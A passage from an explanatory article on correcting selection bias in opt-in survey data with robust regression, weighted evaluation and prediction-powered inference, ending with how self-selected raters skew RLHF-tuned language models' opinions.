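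Sahoo and colleagues prove that, for smooth relationships, RU regression learns at about the same rate as ordinary regression. More data bring the model closer to the robust answer, but that answer may be far from the truth.

### Why a joint ball can reverse two groups

A small example in the same paper shows the difference between limiting selection at each x and limiting it over the whole joint distribution. Respondents fall into two groups, with three-quarters in the larger one. Outcomes are 10 or −10 in the larger group and 4 or −4 in the smaller one, and two-thirds of the respondents in each group have the positive outcome. A model that minimises squared error on the respondents predicts each group's average, which is 3.33 for the larger group and 1.33 for the smaller one.

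Someone worried about selection would probably suspect that people with positive outcomes were more likely to respond, and would move both predictions towards zero. The conditional method does this. With Γ at 1.25, people with negative outcomes, who are one-third of respondents, could be 1.25 × 33.3%, or 41.7%, of the population. That leaves 58.3% with positive outcomes, and the averages fall to 1.67 and 0.67.

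The unconditional version applies the same limits to each combination of group and outcome, relative to everyone else in the sample. Sahoo and colleagues' formulas give these predictions:

| Γ | Conditional: larger group | Conditional: smaller group | Unconditional: larger group | Unconditional: smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 3.33 | 1.33 |
| 1.25 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 2.19 | 1.33 |
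| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Squared errors are much larger for the group with outcomes of 10 or −10 than for the group with outcomes of 4 or −4. The worst joint population therefore includes as many people as the limits allow from the first group, especially those with an outcome of −10, and as few as possible from the second. The second group's mix of outcomes stays the same, so its prediction never changes. Once Γ passes about 1.43, the first group's prediction falls below the second's, although there is no evidence for that order in the data.

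Changing the balance between the groups is also pointless here, because each person's group is an input to the model, which can predict for each group separately. In one of Sahoo and colleagues' simulations, outcomes are unpredictable for 40% of people. For the rest, they are fairly predictable except for the effect of an unrecorded trait that is too rare among respondents. The unconditional method concentrates on the unpredictable group, where no model can do better, and leaves its predictions almost unchanged. The conditional method shifts its predictions for the other group towards the underrepresented outcomes.

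### Two experiments

Sahoo and colleagues first tested RU regression on the records of 19,571 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The models predicted how many days a patient would stay, up to ten, from 20 measurements and demographic traits recorded in the first 24 hours. The researchers biased the training data by oversampling common lengths of stay in one version and rare ones in the other. They tested the models on patients from the original, unbiased data.

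With RU regression, the average squared error on the original population fell as Γ rose from 2 to 16, while the error on the biased population rose. The unconditional version reduced the error on the original population only modestly. Because the researchers knew the bias and had the true outcomes, this is good evidence that the conditional method can work when the chance of being in the data depends on the outcome. The results don't show how strongly real patients or respondents select themselves.

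In the second experiment, described earlier, models trained on the 2021 Household Pulse (1,121,213 responses in all) predicted the PHQ-4 scores, from 0 to 12, of 423,807 BRFSS telephone respondents. As Γ rose, the robust models' loss on the telephone respondents fell at first, then began to rise, while their loss on held-out Household Pulse respondents rose throughout. The conditional method, with weights for observed traits, did better on the telephone data than the unconditional method at every value of Γ, with linear models and with neural networks.

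The telephone survey is an imperfect test because it also has non-response, and because people may admit less to an interviewer than on a screen. The researchers also had to estimate its PHQ-4 scores from reported days of poor mental health, using a curve fitted to 2018 respondents in Oregon, Tennessee, Ohio and Guam. The estimates could be wrong if the pandemic changed the relationship between the two measures, or if that relationship is different in other places.

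The choice of loss raises a further doubt. For a predicted score m and a true score Y, the loss in the paper is

$$L=m-Y\ln m$$

If the model predicts a score of 3, the loss is 3 for someone whose actual score is 0 and −3.6 for someone whose actual score is 6. People with low scores have the largest losses, so the worst plausible population has more of them. For anyone whose predicted score is above 1, robust training can only lower the prediction. This probably applies to most Household Pulse respondents, given how many reported symptoms.

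Lower predictions would help if the telephone respondents had lower scores for any reason, including selection, reluctance to talk about depression on the phone, or a mistake in the estimated scores. Predictions that kept falling would eventually be too low, which fits the later rise in loss. The full Poisson loss has another term, which depends only on Y. Omitting this term doesn't affect ordinary training, but it changes which respondents have the largest losses and therefore what the robust model learns. In the experiment, RU regression reduced the loss on a different survey, but simply lowering the predictions might have done the same.

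### What robustness costs in the running example

In the running example, 30% of people with the same traits hold a view, but 46% of respondents do. People who hold the view respond at a rate of 10%, compared with 6.5% for everyone with these traits. The smallest Γ that covers this selection is therefore 10/6.5, or 1.54. Suppose the analyst happens to choose that value.

RU regression's derivation assumes that outcomes vary continuously. Here the outcome is yes or no, so it's easier to solve the problem directly. Holders make up at least 46% ÷ 1.54 = 30% of the population. Non-holders make up at least 54% ÷ 1.54 = 35%, so holders are at most 65%. If the true share is q and the model predicts h, the average squared error is

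$$q(1-h)^2+(1-q)h^2$$

| Prediction | Loss if 30% hold the view | Loss if 65% hold the view | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.210 | 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 46% (ordinary training) | 0.236 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The robust prediction is 50%, because its loss is 0.250 whatever the true share. It has a better worst case than the 46% prediction, but it's further from the true share, so its loss in the actual population is higher, even though the analyst chose the right Γ.

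For a yes/no outcome and squared error, robust training always moves the prediction towards 50%. It stops there, or at the end of the plausible range if the range doesn't reach 50%. This helps when selection has exaggerated a majority. In the vaccine example, 60% of respondents were vaccinated, compared with 50% of the population. With Γ set to 1.25, the smallest value that covers that selection, the plausible range is 50% to 68% and the robust prediction is 50%, which matches the population.

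The method can make predictions less accurate for rare outcomes that are overrepresented among respondents. If 10% of people hold a view and they are twice as likely to answer as others, 18% of respondents hold it. The smallest Γ that covers the true share is 1.82, which allows shares from 10% to 33%. The robust prediction is 33%, more than three times the true figure.

In *Policy Learning under Biased Sample Selection*, Lei, Sahoo and Wager (2023) use the same selection bound to decide who should receive a treatment after a trial on volunteers. They note that planning for the worst case can be far too pessimistic, because it focuses on populations where every option does badly. Two other criteria can reduce this problem. One is to maximise the smallest possible gain over current practice, which means changing nothing unless the data clearly support a change. The other is to minimise regret,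 which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice for that population.

Under squared error, a prediction's regret is its squared distance from the true share. The prediction with the smallest worst-case regret is therefore the midpoint of the plausible range, which is 47.5% in the running example and 22% for the rare view. Both are closer to the truth than the robust predictions of 50% and 33%, but not as close as the respondents' figures.

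### Choosing the selection bound

The sample contains no information about Γ, for the same reason it contains none about the outcomes of people who didn't answer. Sahoo and colleagues call the lack of a rule for choosing Γ a key limitation of their work, and they suggest two ways to find a reasonable value without outcomes from the target population.

The first needs two samples recruited from different populations. An analyst with data from two hospitals could train a model on each, test it on the other, and see which values of Γ help. This gives only a rough idea of how large Γ should be, because neither hospital is the target population. Two opt-in panels would be less informative, since both could be missing the same people.

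The second method uses observed traits as stand-ins for unobserved ones. The analyst treats one trait, such as education, as if it were the outcome. Among people who match on all the other traits, the analyst computes the ratio between each education level's frequency in the population and in the sample. The analyst repeats this for every trait, ignores the most extreme 1% of ratios at each end, and takes the largest result, or a high quantile of the results, as Γ.

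Education gives a crude version of this, without matching on other traits. The ratio was 2.8 for the Household Pulse but only about 1.1 for the Axios-Ipsos panel, in which 35% of respondents had no more than a high school education. With Γ at 2.8, if 46% of respondents hold a view, anywhere from 16% to 81% of the population could hold it. The method assumes that unrecorded traits affect response about as much as recorded ones do, but a trait such as trust in institutions could matter much more or much less than education.

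An analyst can also leave Γ open and ask how large it would have to be to change a decision. In the running example, 46% of respondents hold the view, and a Γ of about 1.08 is enough to allow a majority in the population. Even very mild selection on unobserved traits could overturn the claim that most people disagree with the view. The analyst can then debate whether selection is that strong without committing to a single robust model.

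Setting the bound too high also hurts performance. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same trade-off for Wasserstein balls and proves a limit on how much worse a model does in the target population than the best possible one. For ordinary training, the limit grows with the full distance between the training and target distributions. For DRO, it grows with only the distance between the ball and the target, but it also includes a penalty that increases with the ball's radius.

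They then simulated a shop that has to order two products before it knows the demand, where running out of the second product costs more. The robust orders included extra stock of the second product, and they did better than orders based on ordinary training when demand rose mainly for that product. When demand rose mainly for the first product, a modest radius made little difference, while a radius several times too large made the robust orders increasingly worse. DRO protects against the most costly change, which may not be the one that happens.

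### Networks that fit their data exactly, and false answers

DRO depends on the model making mistakes during training. If a large network predicts every respondent's outcome perfectly, every loss is zero, and so is any weighted average of the losses. The worst-case risk then equals the average risk, and the robust objective has no effect, though the network may still do badly on people who didn't answer. Importance weights have the same problem with such networks. *Contextures* reports that DRO and reweighting both overfit easily and usually need early stopping or much stronger regularisation than ordinary training does.

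Sahoo and colleagues used early stopping based on the RU loss on held-out data. Overfitting matters less in a survey that records only a few broad traits, because people with identical traits give different answers and no model can match them all. In the running example, 30 of the 65 respondents with identical traits say yes and 35 say no. With dozens of detailed traits, nearly every record is unique, so a network can memorise each person's answer.

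Methods designed for corrupted data, such as false answers, usually reduce the influence of records that fit badly, since those records may be wrong. RU regression increases the influence of these records, because a few badly predicted respondents could represent many people who didn't answer. Sahoo and colleagues point out that the two kinds of robustness conflict.

This is a serious drawback for opt-in surveys. A bogus respondent who claims to be 22 and to hold a licence to operate a nuclear submarine will have a large loss under any sensible model. With Γ at 2, respondents in the worst third get four times the weight of everyone else. If 15% of young people's records are bogus and all of them fall in the worst third, they make up 30% of the reweighted data. An analyst should remove as many false records as possible before using DRO, but screening never catches them all.

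### Comparisons with ordinary training

DRO does better than ordinary training in some cases and worse in others, depending heavily on the choice of 𝒮. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) compares methods on Adult, a standard set of US census records for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000. One group is the 555 Black people who earn more than that, about 1% of the data. After a change in the mix of education levels, accuracy on the worst-off group was 8% with ordinary training, 3% with a standard DRO ball and 56% with group DRO. The paper's variant of group DRO reached 61%.

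These groups partly depend on income, which is the outcome. An analyst can define them among the respondents, but can't use them to learn how many high earners refused to respond. The gain is a good reason to use group DRO when a known group does badly, but it is little evidence about how group DRO handles selection on unobserved traits.

Groups may not need to be defined by hand. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) tests a new method on five tabular datasets. The method estimated the groups itself, and its accuracy on the worst group averaged 72.6%, slightly above the 71.8% that group DRO achieved with the true groups.

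Better ordinary training can also produce large gains in worst-group accuracy. In *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), replacing a standard, ordinarily trained model with a stronger one raised worst-group accuracy on seven of nine datasets, and the average rose from 60% to 68%. Comparing DRO with a weak ordinarily trained model can therefore make DRO look better than it is.

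*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) reports that, in a simulated test, DRO with a Wasserstein ball reduced squared error by 9.7% when the test data came from the training distribution and by 4.8% at the largest shift. If the method's main benefit were protection against the shift, the gain should have grown with the shift, so much of it probably came from DRO acting as regularisation. When the researchers also perturbed the test data, the improvement stayed at about 10% or 11% at every level of shift.

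Results on real tabular data have been less encouraging. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), models predicted unemployment in a population different from the one they were trained on. DRO was 96.1% accurate and group DRO 95.8%. Two widely used tree-based methods with ordinary training were 96.0% and 96.2% accurate. Accuracy isn't a very sensitive measure when it is this high, but nothing here suggests that DRO helped.

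Part of the reason may be that tabular data often have the kind of shift a standard ball handles badly. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined five tabular datasets and over 86,000 model configurations, and found that the most common shift was a change in the outcome among people with the same traits. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 7,650 pairs of training and test populations. In images, most shifts are changes in the inputs, because an image usually contains everything needed to identify what it shows. Zeng and colleagues also write that researchers have recently found DRO ineffective against real shifts in tabular data.

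This supports Sahoo and colleagues' decision to focus on outcomes among people with the same traits. It doesn't show that their method would have done better on these datasets, because a shift between two places or two years may not resemble the difference between people who answer a survey and people who don't.

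## Testing a model for the population before deployment

The most direct way to measure a model's error rate in the population is to draw a small probability sample, find out the true outcome for everyone in it, and count how often the model is wrong. A sample used only for testing can be much smaller than one used for training, so recruiting people by post or phone is more affordable. Without outcomes from the population, an analyst can calculate an upper bound on the model's loss, but only by assuming much more about who ended up in the data.

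### A small random sample against a large set of volunteers

Suppose a model is wrong about 20% of the people in a simple random sample of 1,000. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\times\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{1000}}\approx0.025$$

so the error rate in the population is probably between 17.5% and 22.5%. With 250,000 held-out volunteers, the same formula gives a margin of 0.16 points, but this applies only to people like the volunteers. In the vaccine example, 250,000 held-out respondents would put the crude model's error rate at 40%, give or take 0.2 points, while a random sample of 1,000 would put it at about 50%, the correct figure, give or take 3 points.

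If a model's error rate is 20%, an estimate of that rate from a random sample of 1,000 people has a typical error of 1.3 points. The random sample is therefore more accurate than a volunteer sample of any size if selection shifts the volunteers' error rate by more than 1.3 points. It is much less precise for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the population would supply about 50 of the 1,000 people, and the margin of error for that group would be 11 points.

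These margins assume that everyone in the random sample provides an outcome. Suppose the analyst invites 2,000 people, half of them answer, and the model is wrong about 20% of those who do. By Manski's argument, its error rate in the population could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. If the analyst had invited 10,000 people to get the same 1,000 answers, the range would be 2% to 92%. The published margin would be 2.5 points in both cases. Once a test sample has several hundred answers, money is usually better spent on reminders, larger payments and home visits for people who ignored the invitation than on more invitations.

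### Evaluation with survey weights

Many government surveys deliberately oversample some groups to get enough data on them. The analyst then has to weight the test results. If π is a person's chance of selection, their weight is w = 1/π, and the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R_Q(h)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,L(h(X_i),Y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For example, an analyst might draw 500 people from a group that makes up 5% of the population and 500 from everyone else. If the model's error rate is 40% in the first group and 19% in the second, its overall error rate is 29.5% unweighted and 20% weighted.

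Wadekar and Reiter (2024), in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*, tested weighted evaluation in a simulation where they knew the truth. They treated 116,761 respondents to a US survey on drug use as the whole population. From these they repeatedly drew samples of 10,000, taking a quarter of the people over 65 but only 6% of those aged 18 to 25. They trained models on 80% of each sample to predict illicit drug use in the past year, and tested them on the other 20%. Sensitivity is the share of drug users whom the model identifies, and specificity is the share of non-users whom it correctly clears. The averages over 500 samples were:

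| | Whole population | Unweighted test | Weighted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression: sensitivity | 47.7% | 42.6% | 47.8% |
| Logistic regression: specificity | 91.4% | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| Random forest: sensitivity | 46.0% | 39.9% | 44.4% |
| Random forest: specificity | 92.5% | 94.4% | 92.2% |

Weighting removed nearly all of the error for logistic regression and most of it for the random forest, which combines many decision trees. Some of the forest's remaining error may arise because the simulation's population figures include the 8,000 people in each training set. A forest usually fits its training data very closely, so it would look slightly better on the whole population than on new people.

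Weighting matters less when the weights are similar. Wadekar and Reiter also compared the two methods on real surveys, where the true values were unknown. On the 2017 drug survey, weighting lowered a model's sensitivity from 71% to 63%. On a mental health survey with more even weights, it changed sensitivity and specificity by only about one percentage point.

An unweighted test can also hide a difference between models. In *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models, one with survey weights and one without, to predict diabetes from a US health survey that oversamples older people. Both had an AUC of 0.782 in an unweighted test. In a weighted test, the model trained with weights scored 0.830 and the other 0.809, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

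When a survey recruits in clusters, such as neighbourhoods, the analyst should put each cluster entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise, the model can do well on the test by learning local quirks. Neighbours also tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 people from 50 neighbourhoods provide less information than 1,000 people drawn independently. If the correlation between neighbours' errors is 0.05, the margin of error for a 20% error rate rises from 2.5 points to about 3.5.

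Oh and colleagues turned advice like this into a nine-step guideline, based on a review of 16 methodological papers. Most of the papers covered only a few of the steps. Only four applied survey methods to choosing a model's settings, and two to adjusting a model for deployment. The guideline doesn't solve non-response. Survey organisers often adjust their weights for it, but Wadekar and Reiter point out that the adjusted weights give unbiased results only if people's reasons for not responding meet certain conditions.

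### Training and testing on one random sample

An analyst with a large enough probability sample may want to use it for both training and testing. Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, worked out when the test results apply to the rest of the population. Their main condition is representative training, which means a person's expected prediction is the same whether they are in the test set or outside the sample. A simple random sample, split at random into training and test sets, meets this condition for any learning algorithm. The guarantee comes from the random draws, so it doesn't depend on the model being correct.

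Each person in the test represents some of the people outside the sample. Someone with a 1 in 20 chance of selection stands for 20 people, including themselves, so their result counts 19 times towards the estimate for everyone else. Zhang and colleagues tried this weighting on 10,000 satellite images, using samples of 200 to estimate how accurately a model identified coffee fields in the other images. Across 100 samples, the estimated accuracy averaged within 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy. In a single sample, the estimate was typically off by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

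Their proof covers a classifier that picks each answer at random with its predicted probability, so a 70% prediction becomes a "yes" 70% of the time. It doesn't cover the usual rule of saying "yes" to everything above 50%. An analyst who tests a finished model on a fresh random sample can use either rule.

The analyst can also use the test errors to correct the model's average prediction. If predictions are 3 points too high on average in the test set, the analyst can subtract 3 points from each one. This can make individual predictions worse even when it improves the estimate of the population average. In the satellite example, the correction removed most of the bias, but with one set of inputs it lowered accuracy on individual images from 94.4% to 92.2%. Some corrected probabilities fell below 0 or above 1, and clipping them to that range lost information.

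### Combining a few outcomes with many predictions

Collecting outcomes is expensive, while a model can produce predictions for millions of population records at almost no cost. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. If f is the model, N is the number of population records without outcomes, and n is the number of randomly sampled people with outcomes, the estimate of the population average, in the form given by *PERRY* (2025), is

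$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-f(X_i)\big)$$

The first term is the average prediction, and the second corrects it for the model's average error in the random sample. Suppose a model trained on volunteers predicts that 46% of the population hold a view, and the outcomes in a random sample average 16 points below its predictions. The combined estimate is 30%. This formula is the doubly robust one from the section on reweighting, with every weight set to 1. Equal weights are correct here because the people whose outcomes are known are a random sample.

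The gain in precision depends on how much the model's errors vary from person to person. If 30% of people hold the view, answers across the population have a variance of 0.21, and answers from 1,000 randomly sampled people alone have a margin of error of 2.8 points. If the model's errors have half that variance and N is very large, the margin falls to 2.0 points, the same as for 2,000 randomly sampled people without the model. A model that is 16 points too high for everyone improves precision as much as one with no bias, because the second term removes a constant error.

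A poor model could make the estimate less precise, so later versions multiply its predictions by a number λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-\lambda f(X_i)\big)$$

This estimate is the plain average of the random sample when λ is 0 and the original formula when λ is 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased, and that a suitable λ guarantees a variance no larger than that of the plain average. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes how to choose λ automatically. For a very large N, the best λ is the covariance between predictions and outcomes divided by the variance of the predictions, so it is close to zero when the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes.

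The same formula can estimate a model's error rate. Y is now 1 if the model is wrong about a person and 0 if it is right, and f is an easily computed guess at the chance of an error. This guess can come from the model's confidence. If the model gives its most likely answer a probability of 80%, the guess is 20%. An overconfident model makes these guesses too low, and the random sample corrects for this.

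Survey statisticians already had a similar method, the difference estimator, which Zhang and colleagues describe as exactly unbiased when the analyst trained the model on other data. Both methods need a random sample. If the n people with outcomes are volunteers, the combined estimate in the running example stays at 46%, as the doubly robust estimate did.

### Dividing a drop in performance by cause

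If the random sample shows that a model does worse in the population than among the respondents, the analyst needs to know why. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a model that predicts employment from demographic traits. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, but 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland might have more people whose employment is hard to predict, or people with the same traits might have a different chance of being employed there.

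Their method separates these causes using a shared distribution, a mix of traits that gives most weight to types of people who are common in both places. If a type makes up p(x) of the respondents and q(x) of the population, its share of this mix is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x)+q(x)). A type that is missing from either group gets no weight. As before, ℓ_P(x) and ℓ_Q(x) are the model's average losses on respondents with traits x and on everyone with those traits. The drop in performance is then

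$$R_Q-R_P=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell_P]}_{\text{more hard cases}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q-\ell_P]}_{\text{same traits, different outcomes}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_Q]}_{\text{rare or missing types}}$$

where the subscript S means an average over the shared distribution. Suppose a survey has too few young people, and the model makes these errors:

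| | Young | Old | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 20% | 80% | |
| Share of the shared distribution | 32% | 68% | |
| Share of the population | 50% | 50% | |
| Error rate among respondents | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| Error rate in the population | 40% | 10% | 25% |

Moving from the respondents' mix of ages to the shared mix raises the error rate from 14% to 16.3%. Replacing the respondents' error rates with the population's raises it to 19.5%, and moving to the population's mix of ages brings it to 25%. The three terms are therefore 2.3, 3.2 and 5.5 points, and each suggests a different remedy:

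- **More hard cases.** The respondents include people like these, so the analyst can retrain the model with more weight on them.
- **Same traits, different outcomes.** Reweighting on the recorded traits can't fix this. The analyst needs new outcomes from the population, or an additional trait that explains the difference.
- **Rare or missing types.** The analyst should recruit more people of these types and retrain the model.

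In an opt-in survey, selection on unobserved traits contributes to the second term, but false answers, a change in question wording or the passage of time would too.

The drop can be divided in more than one way. In this example, every type of person appears in both groups, so the analyst could instead apply the respondents' error rates directly to the population's mix of ages. The error rate would then be 20%, so 6 points of the drop would be attributed to the mix of ages and 5 to differences between people of the same age. Cai and colleagues accept that the split between their first and third terms can be somewhat arbitrary, and recommend treating the two as similar in practice.

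The method requires outcomes from the target population, but fewer than would be needed to train a new model. With a random sample of 1,000, the 3.2-point estimate for the second term would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, even if the respondents' error rates were known exactly. A smaller sample might be enough to detect a drop in performance but not to identify its cause.

The second term measures the change in loss, so it can be small even when selection has done harm. In the running example, the 46% prediction has a lower squared error in the population than among respondents, so the second term is negative, which looks like an improvement. The analyst should also compare the average prediction with the average outcome in the random sample, which would reveal the 16-point error.

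### An upper bound without outcomes from the population

When an analyst has no outcomes from the population, *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* offers a limit on how high a model's risk could be there. The analyst must name at least one cause of selection, such as income, and have individual population records of it. For every other trait that might matter, the analyst needs the population's mean and variance, which published statistics often provide.

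Let A be the causes of selection for which the analyst has population records, and B the remaining causes, which only the training data record person by person. Write p for shares among respondents and q for shares in the population. Then

$$R_Q(h)\le\mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{q(A)}{p(A)}\times\frac{\max_b\,p(X,Y\mid A,B=b)}{p(X,Y\mid A)}\times L(h(X),Y)\right]$$

The first factor is an ordinary importance weight for A. The second accounts for B, the remaining causes. The analyst doesn't know how common each combination of these causes is in the population, so the bound uses the value of B that makes the person's traits and outcome most common. The true figure is an average over the values of B, so it can't exceed this maximum.

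In the running example, suppose political interest is the only cause of selection, and a crude model predicts that everyone holds the view. The model is wrong for 54% of respondents and 70% of the population. Of the respondents who aren't interested in politics, 82% don't hold the view, so the second factor for people without the view is 82/54, or about 1.5. Multiplying the 54% error rate by this factor gives a bound of 82%, which would be the error rate if nobody in the population were interested in politics.

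If there were only one such trait, an analyst who knew that 32% of the population were interested could reweight the respondents and get exactly 70%. The bound is for cases with several traits, where published averages don't show how the traits combine. It can be loose because it takes the maximum separately for each outcome. Here it would allow 56% of people to hold the view and 82% not to, which adds up to more than 100%.

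The analyst also has to work out which of the traits recorded in the training data, excluding the outcome, belong in B. To do this, the analyst fits a formula for each person's chance of selection, choosing the coefficients so that the weighted respondents match the population's known means and variances. The analyst repeats this on 1,000 random resamples of the data and keeps the traits whose coefficients are clearly different from zero.

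The researchers tested the bound on synthetic data and on 255,612 participants in All of Us, whom they treated as the whole population. In both cases they created the selection themselves and chose prediction tasks on which it did noticeable harm. An estimate counted as valid if it was no lower than the true loss, apart from a small tolerance:

| | Upper bound | Best weighting method |
|---|---|---|
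| Synthetic data: valid estimates | 90% | 50% |
| Synthetic data: average error, in log loss | +0.06 | −0.01 |
| All of Us: valid estimates | 97% | 82% |
| All of Us: average error, in log loss | +0.06 | −0.01 |

This comparison favours the bound, because weighting estimates the true loss itself and will sometimes fall below it. In these results, the bound was safer for someone who wants to avoid underestimating the loss, but weighting was closer to the true loss on average. In the test on political survey data described in the first section, simple weighting and the bound were both valid in all 20 repetitions.

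The researchers also ran a test using selection they hadn't created. They trained models on emergency patients at a Boston hospital in the MIMIC-IV dataset and treated All of Us as the target population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, they could check the bound against actual outcomes. It came close to the true loss, while the weighting methods did much worse. They had no outcomes to check it against for deaths in hospital. The first two results are encouraging, but they don't show how the models would do in the US population, because All of Us consists of volunteers.

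The bound can be too low when the sample is small or selection is very strong, because some combinations of traits are then missing from the data. It also did poorly on some continuous measurements. When the causes of selection followed a normal distribution, it underestimated the loss about as much as the weighting methods did. The researchers provide checks for these problems, including one for unstable weights.

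No check on the recorded data can reliably detect a cause of selection that nobody recorded. If the survey in the running example hadn't asked about political interest, there would be no trait to put in B, so both factors would equal 1. The "upper bound" would then be 54%, well below the true error rate of 70%. Testing the model on a random sample of just 100 people with known outcomes would give an error rate of about 70%, give or take 9 points.

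## Language models trained and ranked on self-selected raters

Companies tune chatbots on which answers people prefer, and public leaderboards rank chatbots by visitors' votes. These raters are often volunteers or workers who signed up for paid online tasks, while a much wider public uses the chatbots. This is the same mismatch between P and Q as in a survey, but tuning can turn an answer preferred by a modest majority of raters into nearly the only one users see.

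### From a choice between two answers to a tuned model

A language model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the best one. These records are preference data. A second model, the reward model, learns from them to give each answer a score r, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, as *MPO* (2025) explains:

$$P(\text{A chosen over B})=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}$$

The developer then trains the language model to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

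Suppose a model can give a terse, technical answer (A) or a longer one in plain language (B). Of software developers, 80% prefer A, compared with 30% of everyone else. Developers are 70% of the raters but only 20% of the users. With plenty of comparisons, the fitted gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that people choose A:

| | Raters | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Share who are developers | 70% | 20% |
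| Share who prefer A | 65% | 40% |
| Score of A minus score of B | +0.62 | −0.41 |
| How often a model tuned on this group answers A | 99.8% | 1.7% |

The last row assumes that the original model gave each answer half the time. Tuning multiplies the odds of A by e^(score gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, 0.1 here. Raters who favour A by 65 to 35 therefore produce a model that almost always answers A, although most users prefer B. The reward model would score A higher whenever developers made up more than 40% of the raters.

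In the notation of the earlier sections, X is the prompt and the two answers, and Y is the rater's choice. An ordinary survey model with age as an input can cope with having too few old respondents, but a reward model can't, because X normally contains nothing about the rater. Differences between the raters and the wider population that a pollster could observe and correct for therefore become selection on unobserved traits.

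Some datasets also depend on very few people. According to Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 115 people supplied the 169,352 comparisons in HH, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. That is an average of nearly 1,500 each, and the data don't show who made which choice. Volunteer projects can draw on far more people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one with over 13,000 contributors, but says their demographic skews can still be expected to affect the values in the data.

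### Whose survey answers models match

The best-known early measurement comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, read off the probability that each model assigned to each option, and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their score for a question with N ordered options is

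$$1-\frac{W}{N-1}$$

W is the average number of steps along the scale that answers must move for the two distributions to match. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next option scores 0.67 and one that always picks the opposite end scores 0. The overall score is the average over all questions.

Every one of the 60 groups was closer to the general population than any model was. These are the scores for two models from OpenAI, davinci, which had learned only from internet text, and text-davinci-003, a later model tuned on human feedback:

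| Match with the answers of | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative people | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderates | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberals | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| People with incomes under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| People with incomes of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model matched every group less well, but the decline was smallest for liberals and people with high incomes. It typically put over 99% of its probability on one option, even though people within any group disagree. The worked example shows how tuning can cause this.

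Santurkar and colleagues note that the tilt towards liberal and better-off people fits the raters OpenAI had described for an earlier model, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. People over 65 were among the groups that all nine models matched poorly. But the researchers don't conclude that the raters caused the tilt, because OpenAI hadn't published who rated its commercial models. A tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, behaved much like the untuned ones. The benchmark is also biased, since Pew's panel consists of the few people who agreed to join.

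Later work casts doubt on the precision of such scores. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares two ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model: reading the probabilities of the options, as Santurkar's team did, and asking the model to write out percentages. The two methods can give different most likely answers for the same group and question. A small difference between groups on one measure may therefore not appear on the other.

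Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, tested everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing, instead of survey questions. YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to each country on age, gender, education and region. For each prompt, people chose between a default answer from Meta's Llama model and three that the researchers had selected to express different values, for example religious, secular and balanced. In every country, people's choices spread widely across the study's two scales of values. All 21 language models tested gave almost exclusively secular and individualistic answers in English, and only 41% of people had preferences within the models' range. The analysis left out every case where someone chose the default Llama answer, so it may understate how many people are content with what models already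 offer.

### Datasets with broader sets of raters

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to record who the raters were and to match some of them to a census. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then held 8,011 conversations, many about values or controversial topics, with 21 models. At the start of each conversation, they rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". The UK and US samples, of about 300 people each, matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained.

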